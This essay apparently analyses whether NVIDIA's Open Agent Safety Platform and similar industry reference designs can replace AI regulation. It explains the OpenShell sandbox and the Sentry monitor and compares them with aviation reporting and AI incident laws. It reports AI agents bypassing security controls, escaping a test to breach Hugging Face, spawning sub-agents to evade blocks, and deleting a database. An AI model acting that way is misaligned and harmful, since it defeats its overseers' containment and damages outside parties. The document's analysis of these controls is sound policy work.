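# Reference designs and AI safety: can open industry platforms take the place of regulation?

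## What a reference design is and what regulation does

A reference design is a detailed technical plan, written by engineers, that a vendor or consortium publishes for other companies to copy or adapt in their own products. Chip makers publish many of them, because a customer who starts from a nearly finished design for a phone or circuit board will probably buy the chip it is built around. Regulation works through legally binding rules, which public authorities write and which carry penalties for breach. Both reference designs and regulation can affect whether a product hurts anyone.

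On 28 September 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA released a platform for containing AI agents, systems in which an AI model acts through tools, such as by running code or calling online services. The platform includes open-source software and a hardware design that, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), requires supported chips. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has consistently opposed government-mandated rules for AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026), he sees AI safety as an infrastructure problem that better engineering will solve. If he is right, a good design that companies adopt voluntarily could achieve what other people want laws to achieve.

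### Where reference designs come from

Developing a mobile phone involves designing the chips, software, circuit board and body, and managing the project, including buying the parts. Nokia, Motorola and Samsung traditionally did all of this themselves. *Platforms, Network Effects and Small Business Dynamics in China* (Ding and Pan, 2011) traces how MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip maker, opened the business to firms that could do very little of this work.

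MediaTek, which had made controller chips for DVD players, began work on a phone chipset in 2001. The chipset combined the radio and multimedia processors and came with an operating system and software for features such as the camera and the music player. When MediaTek took it to mainland China in 2003, the established brands doubted its quality, and the small firms did not know how to build a phone around it. So MediaTek added a reference design for the phone's main circuit board, the software source code, and the design notes for a complete phone, a package the trade calls a turnkey solution. It also set up its own design house in Taiwan to promote the package. The design house needed three to four months to develop a phone, six at most, while design houses that used rival chips generally took six to nine months and sometimes a year.

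By 2010 about 500 design houses, most of them on MediaTek's platform, were supplying circuit boards to some 2,000 assemblers in Shenzhen, which rarely employed more than a few dozen people each. Ding and Pan estimate that China's smaller makers turned out at least 400 million phones that year. (The counts are rough. Informal firms leave no statistics, so the two researchers relied on fieldwork and interviews.)

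Qualcomm, an American rival, started a similar programme in 2011. In *Meeting the Demands of Today's Very Rapid Product Cycles* (2013), a Qualcomm executive wrote that more than 40 manufacturers had released more than 170 devices based on its designs by January 2013, some in 60 days or less. These are the seller's own figures, but it is plausible that manufacturers took part because the designs saved them time and money, since no authority required them to.

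The design cut costs and spread through the whole Shenzhen trade, but legally required quality testing added costs and reached about one assembler in six. Only 350 of the 2,000 assemblers held the government's permission to produce phones, which obliged them to send their phones for official testing. Most assemblers tested their own phones instead, saving 250,000 yuan in fees and 20 days of waiting. The fees were large for such firms, whose biggest single risk, the moulds for a phone's body, cost 150,000 to 300,000 yuan. MediaTek's package probably also made the inspectors' job harder, since it let hundreds of very small firms into the business.

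Many safety designs are more like the test than the circuit board, because they burden the adopter while part of the benefit goes to other people.

### Neighbouring terms

People use "reference design" loosely for several neighbouring things, which differ mainly in who controls them.

A reference implementation is working code or hardware that shows a design or standard in operation, and others can often use it as it is. CERN's first web server program was a reference implementation for the early web. A customer who has only a reference design still has to build the product.

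A technical standard is more formal. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade defines it as a document from a recognised body that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for products, "with which compliance is not mandatory". The American National Standards Institute reprints that definition in a handbook (ANSI, 2022) and warns that people often confuse standards with technical regulations, which the agreement defines as mandatory.

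A default is the setting a product has if nobody changes it. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes one default of the company's runtime for agents (the software environment in which an agent runs) as "Deny access by default". A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or an industry that no law requires it to keep. It need not involve any engineering.

| | Who writes it | Who can change it |
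|---|---|---|
| Reference design | A vendor or consortium | The publisher, in a new version; each adopter, in its own product |
| Reference implementation | Usually the design's publisher, a standards body or a volunteer project | The maintainers; with open code, anyone in their own copy |
| Technical standard | A recognised standards body | That body, by its own procedure |
| Default | The maker of the product | The maker, in any update; the user, unless the maker locks it |
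| Voluntary commitment | The company or trade group that makes the promise | The same company or group, whenever it likes |
| Binding rule | A legislature or regulator | The legislature or regulator; courts can strike it down |

In every row except the last, a company that dislikes the content can alter it, switch it off or ignore it without breaking the law. Doing so may still damage its relationships with customers or business partners.

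### What a binding rule can do

A legislature can use a binding rule to do six things. It can require everyone the rule covers to act, including firms that don't want to. It can set a minimum level of protection, require companies to disclose what they do and what went wrong, and give officials the power to inspect. It can punish violations. It can also help injured people seek compensation by giving them a legal duty to rely on in court.

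Of these things, a published design can by itself only set a minimum level, and only in products that use the design as published, though its effect there can be strong. Legal scholars have argued since the 1990s that technical design works as a kind of law. Grimmelmann (2005) summarises the best-known version, by Lawrence Lessig, as the claim that decisions about the internet's technical future "will have the force of law". Joel Reidenberg made a similar case in 1998 under the name *lex informatica*, the rules that technology and networks impose on flows of information. According to lecture notes from the University of Oslo, he saw advantages over ordinary law in that technical rules cross borders, are easy to tailor, and enforce themselves automatically and in advance. Advance enforcement is useful for software that acts in seconds, because a blocked network connection can prevent damage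 that a fine would only punish afterwards.

But the force of law that these writers describe applies only to those already inside the system. A runtime can restrict an agent, but it can't make a company install it or stop the company from loosening the settings when they get in the way. NVIDIA's software includes a tool that uses formal logic to check whether an agent's permissions stay inside a boundary, but the operator sets that boundary, so the proof can be correct even if the boundary is far too wide. Something else has to oblige companies to adopt the runtime with adequate settings.

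A reference design can make disclosure and inspection much easier, for example by keeping a log of everything an agent tried to do, and open code lets outsiders study the design itself. But neither gives outsiders the right to see how a given company has set it up, or to read the log after an accident. Private inspection can be serious. NVIDIA runs an AI Systems Inspection Lab that six certification firms, including TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, recognise as part of their own process. But companies go to private certifiers because they want a certificate, while an inspector with legal powers can inspect a company that doesn't want one.

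A reference design is weakest at punishment. Its publisher can withhold licences and technical support, but Ding and Pan's account suggests that this may achieve little once the design is in circulation. MediaTek had only 134 licensed customers, some of them brand-name phone makers, in a trade with about 500 design houses. The unlicensed houses bought their chips through traders or from licensed firms and got the development kit from friends and former colleagues. A gatekeeper can punish more effectively. This is a private party, such as a browser maker or code host, that can refuse or penalise products that don't follow a design. Its power to do so comes from its market position, so a design without a gatekeeper's backing lacks that power.

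Similarly, a customer can write compensation into a contract, but a stranger whose systems another company's agent has damaged has no contract with anyone involved and needs the law. A well-known design can help such a person indirectly, since a court might take it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Legislators can also give a design legal effect through a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes liability for those who follow a named standard or framework.

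A rule is not effective merely because it is law. The Shenzhen testing requirement was a legal duty, but five in six assemblers escaped it. A fair comparison is between how companies actually use a design and how authorities actually enforce a rule.

### Substitute and complement

*Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) describes technological tools that regulators can use "to support or replace legal rules", which is close to the distinction here between complements and substitutes. A design is a substitute for a rule if it gives the protection without the rule, and a complement if each works better with the other. A legislature can leave the matter alone if designs are substitutes, but doing so wastes much of their value if they are complements.

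An open platform can most plausibly replace regulation where the harm falls on the adopter or where buyers can see the quality for themselves. The Shenzhen phones are some evidence of this. The president of the city's phone association told Ding and Pan that failure rates had fallen to a tenth of their early level. He was not a neutral witness, but they describe a mechanism that would produce such a fall. Licensed design houses reported bugs to MediaTek, its engineers helped fix them, and the fixes built up on the platform for everyone. Engineers who changed jobs carried the fixes to the unlicensed firms. Sellers lose money on phones that break, so most of this could happen without an inspector.

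Voluntary designs are likely to work well against harm to the developer or its customers, but less well against external harm, which falls on other people. Tom's Hardware reports incidents of both kinds involving AI agents. One coding agent deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds, which gives any business that hears of it a reason to buy containment. Other agents, from OpenAI, gained unauthorised access to government websites. The victims in that case were outsiders, whose losses affect the developer's finances only through a court, a regulator or bad publicity.

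The phone business also has a modest example of reference designs and requirements as complements. Qualcomm (2023) announced reference designs for 5G modems that were already certified for the networks of the major mobile operators. Manufacturers have a reason to use such a design because it makes the operators' certification requirement easy to meet. The operators are private companies, but a public authority could set up the same arrangement.

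A design may also fit neither word if it persuades legislators to drop a rule but gives only part of the protection the rule would have given. Katyal (2022), reviewing decades of "muted, if not absent, regulation" of the internet, asks who wins and loses when technical norms develop outside clear legal limits. If only careful firms adopted a design, careless firms would be as free as before, and the public might believe that someone had dealt with the problem.

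### Four questions for each case

We can check whether a design worked as a substitute for regulation, because other industries have tried shared designs and voluntary codes for long enough to leave records. We use four questions to find what is relevant in those records.

1. Who adopted the design? Adoption here means actual use in running systems. Joining a partner list does not count, and neither does praise. The Free Press Journal, in *'People Need To Have Confidence In AI'*, makes the point about NVIDIA's launch, which came with more than 100 industry partners: "reference design" means that those partners still have to build and ship products. A count also needs a total to set it against. Qualcomm's 170 devices sound like a lot, but the number gives no idea of the share of phones on sale.

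2. Did it work as used? A design can pass every test in its maker's laboratory and fail in the field because customers left a part out, set it up badly or turned it off. Where possible the evidence should be about harm, such as crashes or break-ins, and only failing that about features installed.

3. Did it reach those who create the most risk? A high average can hide a bad remainder. If nine firms in ten adopt a design and the tenth causes most of the damage, the design has done little. The missing firms may be the poorest and most careless, like the assemblers who skipped testing, or they may be the strongest. An old market forecast, ABI Research's *Two-Thirds of Smartphones Will be Chipset Vendor Reference Designs by 2019*, expected chip makers' designs to take over most of the phone market and still make little headway at the top, where Samsung and Apple kept control of their own. With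 AI there is a further group, people who mean harm. They have no reason to install a containment system on their own agents, and Tom's Hardware remarks that the debate over rogue agents hardly touches on them.

4. What pressure stood behind it? Companies may adopt a design because it saves money, because customers ask for it, because a gatekeeper will otherwise shut them out, or because they expect a law if they do not. Only the first two show that the design can manage without outside compulsion. If uptake rose after a government threatened to legislate, the threat deserves some of the credit, and nobody can assume that the same design would have spread without it. This is usually the hardest of the four to settle, because companies rarely announce that they acted out of fear of a law. The order of events helps: when the design came out, when the threat came, and which of the two the rise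 in adoption followed.

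## NVIDIA's agent safety platform and the alliance around it

NVIDIA announced the Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. It combines OpenShell, a runtime that confines an agent in software, with Sentry, a monitor that runs on a separate chip and can cut the agent off. NVIDIA presented the platform as a response to recent incidents in which agents had bypassed the security controls in their own applications to finish a task.

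OpenShell was already six months old by then. NVIDIA (2026) had released it in March with a toolkit for building agents, and in June NVIDIA still described it as being in "early preview". Sentry was new. On 21 October the company combined both with its latest hardware under a further name, the OpenShell Reference Architecture. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026), Vera Rubin systems run the AI model, Vera processors run the agent and its tools inside OpenShell, and BlueField-4 units run Sentry. NVIDIA sells all of this hardware, and a customer who follows the whole design buys a good deal of it. (Jensen Huang, who launched both designs as chief executive, resigned on 12 November. NVIDIA appointed its finance chief, Colette Kress, as his interim successor.)

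### One request through OpenShell

Suppose a company wants a coding agent to fix a fault in its online shop. To do so, the agent has to read a bug report that the company keeps with an outside code host.

The company first creates a sandbox, a sealed-off environment on a computer, and puts the agent inside. In March NVIDIA said that existing coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could run in OpenShell unmodified. The kernel, the core of the computer's operating system, restricts which files and networks the agent can reach. According to NVIDIA, the same restrictions cover any code the agent writes and any programs it starts, so the agent should not be able to avoid them by using another program.

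By default, the agent can reach nothing outside the sandbox. The company then writes a policy that lists the exceptions. Each exception can specify which program may make a request, which service it may contact, which part of that service it may access, and whether it may read or write there. For this job, the company might allow the agent to read one project's bug reports and nothing else.

HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* explains that the only network route out of the agent's sandbox runs through the supervisor, a separate program that checks each request against the policy. When the agent asks to read the bug report, the request matches a rule, so the supervisor lets it through. If the agent then tried to delete the report through the same service, the supervisor would block it.

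The code host also requires a key that proves the request comes from an authorised customer. The agent never holds the real key. The supervisor keeps it and adds it to the request after the other checks have succeeded, so an outsider who tricks the agent into revealing its secrets doesn't get a working key.

OpenShell logs every decision to allow or refuse a request. After a refusal, the agent can propose a change to the policy, and a person decides whether to accept it. Salesforce has connected this step to its chat program, Slack, so that staff can read the log and respond to proposals there. The tool for checking permissions can show staff a specific action that the proposed change would allow but the company's limits would not. Companies with many agents manage all the sandboxes and policies from a central gateway. Another component controls which AI model receives the agent's questions,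 so that sensitive material can stay with a model on the company's own machines.

The main idea is to put the controls where the agent can't change them. Many coding agents have their own safety instructions and checks, which NVIDIA criticises in its March post as "guardrails living inside the same process they're supposed to be guarding". An agent that has gone wrong, or that an attacker has taken over, may ignore an instruction, but it can't ignore a closed network connection in the same way.

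This works best when someone can write down in advance what the agent will need. Often nobody can, since companies use agents precisely for jobs whose steps they don't know beforehand. NVIDIA acknowledges in the same post that developers want agents that are safe, capable and autonomous, but can reliably get only two of the three with existing approaches. OpenShell lets the agent ask for more permissions as it works. But every request takes up someone's time, and a busy team may start approving them unread or widen the policy until the requests stop. An agent can also do harm within its permissions. If it is allowed to write to a customer database, it can fill the database with errors.

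### Sentry and the case for a second guard

OpenShell runs on the same computer as the agent, so an agent that broke out of its sandbox might be able to interfere with the software meant to restrain it. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NVIDIA patched 18 flaws, some of them critical, in OpenShell and a related package, NemoClaw.

Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit that the agent cannot access. A data processing unit is a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. According to NVIDIA (2026), in its large Vera Rubin systems the unit sits on the only path between the agent's machine and the AI model. An agent needs the model to decide what to do next, so a device on that path can monitor the exchanges and stop the agent by closing the path.

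According to NVIDIA's September release, Sentry inspects the agent's requests and the responses, checks the agent's identity, and controls its access to data, tools and services. HotHardware adds that it inspects the agent's reasoning. NVIDIA's engineers recommend trusting an agent with more authority only as its reasoning becomes more visible. Sentry also looks for groups of agents acting together. Reuters' *Nvidia releases AI safety software* quotes Ali Golshan, a senior director at NVIDIA, on agents that "spawn" sub-agents to get around a block on the main one.

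NVIDIA says that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary. HotHardware says the company has given few details of what this means. The figure seems to measure how fast Sentry reacts after it recognises a violation, and recognising the violation is probably harder. An agent that misuses a service it is allowed to use never tries to leave its boundary, so Sentry would have to recognise the harm from the content of the agent's requests. NVIDIA's September and October releases cite no outside test of either component.

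The company also claims, again citing its own figure, that Sentry on BlueField-4 increases the number of agents a system can handle by up to 20%. If customers saw the same increase, they would have a reason besides safety to install Sentry, much as the Shenzhen phone makers had a reason to use MediaTek's circuit board.

### What is open and what needs NVIDIA hardware

OpenShell is fully open source under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products. HotHardware reports that it runs on both x86 and Arm processors, the two families found in most computers. NVIDIA is more cautious, saying that OpenShell "can be extended" to chips from Arm and Intel, and Reuters reports that NVIDIA is still working with those two companies on it. Reuters also says that OpenShell uses features of NVIDIA's Vera processors. These accounts are compatible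 if the basic software runs widely but some protections still depend on those features.

In November NVIDIA gave up sole control of OpenShell by donating it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a part of the non-profit Linux Foundation that looks after widely used software for running cloud services. The community and the organisations that use OpenShell will now govern it, according to IT Pro's *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia*. Competitors have less reason to fear that NVIDIA will steer the software towards its own chips, which removes one obstacle to adoption.

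NVIDIA describes Sentry, by contrast, as a reference system design and builds it on DOCA, the company's software for BlueField units. NDTV's syndicated report *Amid AI Agents Going Rogue, Nvidia Launches New Security 'Kill Switch'* called both tools open source, but NVIDIA's release uses that term only for OpenShell. The "open" in the platform's name thus covers both free software that anyone can run and a hardware monitor available only to NVIDIA's customers.

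It is unclear how many of them can get Sentry yet. NVIDIA's September release says where to download the software but gives no date for Sentry. HotHardware wrote at the time that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers. In October NVIDIA announced that the reference architecture, including Sentry, was "now available", but the small print of the same release says that many of the products and features described "remain in various stages" and will be offered on a "when-and-if-available basis". It remains unconfirmed whether a customer could order a working Sentry system by then.

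A company also doesn't need Sentry to count as a user of the platform. Mascellino (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, describes Sentry as optional, and NVIDIA invites organisations to deploy whichever elements suit them. A firm on a partner list may therefore have only the free half of the platform.

### Partner lists and actual use

NVIDIA has published three lists of companies since September, and the two best-known AI developers on them came and went.

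| NVIDIA's list | What NVIDIA says of the companies | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | More than 100 are "working with" the platform's technologies | Absent | Absent |
| 21 October | They are "working with" the reference architecture | Listed | Listed, as Google Cloud |
| 1 December | Ten named companies have "adopted" OpenShell | Not among the ten | Not among the ten |

Google worked with NVIDIA on OpenShell both before and after the September list omitted it. HotHardware attributed its absence, and that of OpenAI, Meta, AMD and Intel, to competition with NVIDIA in AI chips. But NVIDIA had named Google in March as one of the security companies making their tools compatible with OpenShell, and it named Google Cloud again in June. In November the two companies said they were connecting OpenShell with Agent Substrate, Google's open-source software for managing large numbers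 of agents. These announcements do not show that Google runs its own agents inside OpenShell.

OpenAI's role is less clear. At the September launch, Free Press Journal relayed a comment that OpenAI was missing from the public list although both companies said it was involved. Justin Boitano, NVIDIA's vice president for enterprise AI, would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic planned to use the platform to monitor their training runs, and referred reporters to the two developers. OpenAI did appear in the October list, but that release's only specific statement about it is that customers can run its agents on OpenShell. NVIDIA had already said the same of Codex in March, and an agent can run unmodified in someone else's sandbox without its developer doing anything.

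In the October release, NVIDIA says it is working with unnamed "model builder partners" on using OpenShell for advanced model research. OpenAI may be one of them. At most, the public record supports the claim that OpenAI has some working relationship with NVIDIA over OpenShell. Neither company has confirmed that OpenAI tests its own models in it.

Anthropic's involvement is better documented, but the documented part also concerns customers. Its Claude Managed Agents service runs the program that directs an agent on one server and the sandboxes where the agent works on another. The integration with OpenShell and BlueField lets a business control what the agent can reach from those sandboxes. In NVIDIA's December release, an Anthropic manager recommends the combination to regulated industries. The product is for companies that buy agents, while the escapes that prompted the platform happened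 in AI developers' own tests.

The verbs in the announcements can also be vague. A company that "works with" a design may run it for thousands of customers or may only have sent engineers to a meeting. The clearest case of use is ServiceNow, which makes business software. In October it announced the general availability of ServiceNow Arc, a personal agent whose limits OpenShell enforces, so paying customers can get a product that depends on the runtime. According to NVIDIA, Cadence, which makes chip design software, was using OpenShell by June to secure an agent that checks chip designs. NVIDIA was that agent's first customer. In September NVIDIA also said that SpaceXAI was using the platform for its Cursor coding agents and Grok models, but did not say on what scale.

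Other entries are much weaker. The Spanish banks BBVA and Santander are "exploring" the architecture. SAP was embedding OpenShell in one of its products in September and was still integrating the wider architecture with that product in October. Even NVIDIA's December list, which uses the stronger word "adopted", covers different kinds of involvement. Databricks, one of the ten, is launching a "reference workflow" that combines OpenShell with its own data tools. This is another reference design for customers to follow, and it is unclear how many will use it.

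The totals don't settle how many organisations use OpenShell. In December NVIDIA said that "hundreds of organizations" were working with it, and explained that this included building with it, contributing code and writing extensions. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Nvidia передала независимому фонду систему защиты автономных ИИ-агентов* (2026), says that more than 100 organisations already use OpenShell and that the community has made over 10,000 changes to the code. It gives no source for either number. It also says that OpenShell had launched a year earlier, when it had been eight months, and its "more than 100" users look a lot like the 100 organisations that NVIDIA said in September were working with the platform.

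One figure on OpenShell's use from outside NVIDIA dates from the software's first week, in March. TechTarget's *Nvidia NemoClaw, JFrog shore up OpenClaw security* cited Torsten Volk, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who said there were "tons more runtimes like OpenShell" and that it had 55 stars on GitHub, a site where developers publish code and use stars roughly as bookmarks. NanoClaw, a slimmed-down agent that runs in its own containers, had more than 20,000. Stars are a poor measure of use, and a first-week count is almost no guide to OpenShell's use by December.

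Huang spoke in October of companies preparing to deploy "billions of AI agents", but NVIDIA hasn't said what share of the agents now in use run inside OpenShell. From the record, we can conclude only that within nine months of its release, OpenShell had become part of at least a few commercial products and many firms had shown interest. That is about the least one would expect of a free tool from the world's largest chip company. It isn't known whether OpenShell has spread among the developers with the most capable models, which is the question that matters most for external harm.

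### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, hosts about 3 million models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With Microsoft, Anthropic, Palantir On Board*. Later incidents included a breach of an Australian government system and attempts to get into dozens of US government and university websites, according to NDTV. A few days before NVIDIA's launch, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after another agent got past its network restrictions.

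At the launch, Boitano said that, from what NVIDIA knew, the platform "could have stopped the breach if it was being used in frontier labs" for testing models early on. Reuters paraphrased this as "would have stopped" and dropped the condition. The headline of Kobie (2026), *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*, kept the "could".

The claim is plausible as engineering. A closed test is about the easiest case for a rule that denies everything by default, because an agent in such a test has no legitimate reason to use the open internet, so nobody has to guess which websites it will need. A monitor on separate hardware would have given OpenAI a second chance to notice and stop the agents if the first barrier failed.

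But OpenAI had already put the agents in an environment that was supposed to hold them, and they got out. NVIDIA's engineers say the security controls in place "were insufficient", so they must be claiming that their own would have been sufficient. That is hard to know without testing OpenShell and Sentry against similar agents, and agents being tested for their hacking skills are hard for any container to hold. NVIDIA has reported no such experiment in its releases. It also has an interest in the answer, because it sells the protection and is buying Hugging Face, the victim of the breach. According to Asianet Newsable's *The OpenAI Agent Breach That Led To Nvidia's $13B Hugging Face Deal*, NVIDIA has agreed to pay about $11.9 billion for the company, plus up to $1 billion to retain its staff, and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

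Boitano's "if" implies that the leading developers weren't using OpenShell for their tests, although it had been free to download for about four months when the breach happened. That would be understandable, since the software was an early preview and NVIDIA had not yet announced Sentry. Still, the episode is a small piece of evidence that publishing a safety tool doesn't ensure its use where it is needed.

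Running all its own agents inside OpenShell would not have made Hugging Face any safer from OpenAI's agents. Only the developer running the test could install that protection, although in this case only outsiders needed it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded that the company needed open AI models to defend itself because it couldn't rely on closed models controlled by other firms. Open models might help a victim respond faster, but the victim still has no say in whether the attacker's agents are contained.

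NVIDIA's engineers like to compare OpenShell to the web browser, which made the internet safer by isolating each page so that a malicious one couldn't infect the rest of the computer. The comparison obscures a difference in who benefits. People who install such a browser protect themselves, but when a company contains an agent, much of the benefit goes to strangers, who can't reward the company and may never find out.

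NVIDIA could in principle give companies a stronger reason to contain their agents by making containment a condition of buying its chips, on which most leading developers depend. It has announced no such condition, and imposing one would annoy its largest customers. For now, the pressure on OpenAI to contain its agents comes from the publicity, its own customers, and the prospect of legal action or new laws.

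### The Open Secure AI Alliance and SAFE

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA started with more than 120 other organisations, has a proposal for who should hear about containment failures. The Linux Foundation governs the Alliance and now also governs OpenShell, through its cloud software foundation. The Alliance was public by late July 2026, when Infosecurity Magazine, which published Mascellino's report, ran the headline "NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names".

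The Open Secure AI Alliance argues on its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, that defenders need AI models and tools that they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. It also argues that the safety debate has focused too much on the model, when security depends on the whole system around it, including the runtime, the permissions and the means of recovery after a failure. Companies, researchers and governments can join, and the alliance invites them to contribute tools and research, work on shared standards and help shape guidance for regulators. The website mentions no penalty for members that do none of this.

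The proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the trade press reported on 6 August. According to the Alliance's summary, SAFE would confidentially collect and analyse AI incidents and near misses, promptly notify affected parties, and turn recurring failures into controls that everyone can use. Including near misses is sensible, because an agent that almost escapes from one company's test may reveal a weakness that other companies share. Notifying affected parties would help a victim such as Hugging Face, which might otherwise have to work out for itself whose agents are in its systems.

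Much of the scheme is still undecided. The summary uses the word "promptly" but sets no specific deadline, and it doesn't define a near miss. It also doesn't specify who would receive the reports or whether an employee could file one without the employer's consent. In early September the Alliance was still inviting comments on the draft. NVIDIA's release of 28 September lists SAFE among the Alliance's projects but doesn't indicate that it had begun taking reports, and whether it has begun since is unconfirmed.

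### What pilots get in return for reporting

The United States has run a confidential reporting scheme for aviation since 1976, and its history shows what SAFE would need. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but TWA never received the warning.

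The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a reporting programme. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the programme. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, removes the names, and passes on warnings about hazards.

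Besides confidentiality, pilots who report their mistakes get some protection from penalties. Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days will normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. This doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or people whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. A separate federal regulation stops the FAA from using the reports against the people who filed them, except for crimes and accidents.

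So pilots have a selfish reason to report, because a regulator could otherwise punish them. The Alliance can promise confidentiality but not immunity, because it can't impose penalties itself and has no authority over the agencies and courts that can. A company's lawyers might well advise against telling SAFE about an escape, since the report could be used as evidence in a later lawsuit. If SAFE offers no benefit to offset that risk, its contributors may be mainly the companies with the least to hide.

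The aviation system also handles accidents separately from voluntary reports. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, immediately after an accident, while the voluntary scheme collects errors that did no damage. Even with immunity on offer, pilots choose what to report, so nobody can work out from the number of reports how often a given mistake happens, and the same would be true of SAFE.

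### Reporting duties in AI law

The law already requires some AI developers to report safety incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

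The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An official code of practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, sets specific deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

These laws specify what the summary of SAFE leaves open, such as who receives a report, when it is due and the penalty for not reporting. They also apply to companies that would never join an alliance. Their weakness is that a reporting duty with penalties needs a definition of an incident, and some events can fall outside it. California's definition covers catastrophic harm, as well as loss of control over a model if it results in death or injury. The Hugging Face breach apparently injured no one. The law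 also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if this reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that escape from a hacking test meet that description. A near miss that harms nobody will usually be even less likely to qualify.

The California law also doesn't require the developer to tell the company whose systems its agents have entered. SAFE could therefore help by collecting the near misses that the laws leave out and by warning victims directly. But it gives a developer with an embarrassing secret no reason to take part. A legislature could provide one, as the FAA does, by offering leniency to companies that report accidental failures within a few days and denying it to those that hide them.

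## The argument for shared platforms in place of new law

Jensen Huang argued against new AI laws in interviews, speeches and a post on X in September and October 2026. Together, his statements form an argument with four premises.

1. Safety is an engineering problem. At a meeting that King Charles hosted on 17 September, Huang said that developers should test AI products in sealed laboratories before release, as the makers of cars and aircraft engines do. He called this "good old-fashioned engineering", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Regulate the products*.

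2. Markets punish unsafe products. A company that lacks confidence in its product should hold it back, and Huang thinks companies already have every reason to do so. "The market forces are already there," he said in remarks that Business Today reported. "We don't need any new laws."

3. Existing liability law covers what markets miss. Huang told Ezra Klein, who hosts a New York Times podcast, that a lab whose experiments escape and cause damage could face civil and criminal liability. Governments have plenty of laws already and should apply them, he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*.

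4. Shared tools make safety cheap. Huang comes closest to this in his launch statement for the Open Agent Safety Platform, which Townhall (2026) reprinted. He described the platform as the beginning of an open ecosystem for safe agents. He didn't discuss cost there, but the argument needs this premise, because a company will contain its agents more readily if someone else has already paid to develop the containment.

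Huang concludes that AI as such needs no new laws.

Even if safety is an engineering problem, it does not follow that shared platforms can take the place of new law. Aircraft engines, Huang's own comparison, are also an engineering problem, and in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration must certify an engine's design before an airline can fly with it.

The premise about markets has a different gap. Huang advised the labs, "Don't ship the product", but OpenAI hadn't shipped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It was testing them, and customers can't reject a product that nobody has offered for sale. Huang told Klein that if the labs really can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Customers can't do that, but a lab's owners can, and so can a public authority with the power to inspect the lab and order it to stop. Huang's toughest statement about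 safety therefore seems to need a means of enforcement that his other premises leave out.

### What Huang concedes

Huang objects to blanket rules for AI as a technology, but he accepts rules for products that contain it. According to CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*, he said in the Klein interview that the American road safety regulator should write new rules for robotaxis if the current ones fall short. He would also add laws to the existing regulations for healthcare and transport where an AI deployment goes wrong. Whiteside reports in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation* that Huang generally opposes new regulation until someone has shown a gap.

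Huang also supports third-party safety auditors. According to Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, he endorsed the part of a letter from more than 1,300 AI lab employees that asked for them. He said that NVIDIA puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI labs put 80% into capability. He expects the labs' ratio to reverse.

The balance between making models capable and checking them may change. But if Huang is right about the present balance, it counts against his premise about markets. The labs have had paying customers for years, and by his figures those customers have so far given them more reason to improve capability than to check their models.

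Huang has also said different things about how fast companies should move. At one conference he said that they should pause or pace their work if it felt out of control. Weeks later he told CBS News that the industry should go as fast as it can, and that it would never ship products before they were ready. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) treats the CBS remarks as a hardening of his view. A charitable reading is that he wants every company to go as fast as it safely can and to judge the limit for itself. He and his opponents disagree about whether companies judge that limit well.

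### Other reasons to prefer shared tools

Some of the best arguments for shared platforms don't depend on anything Huang said.

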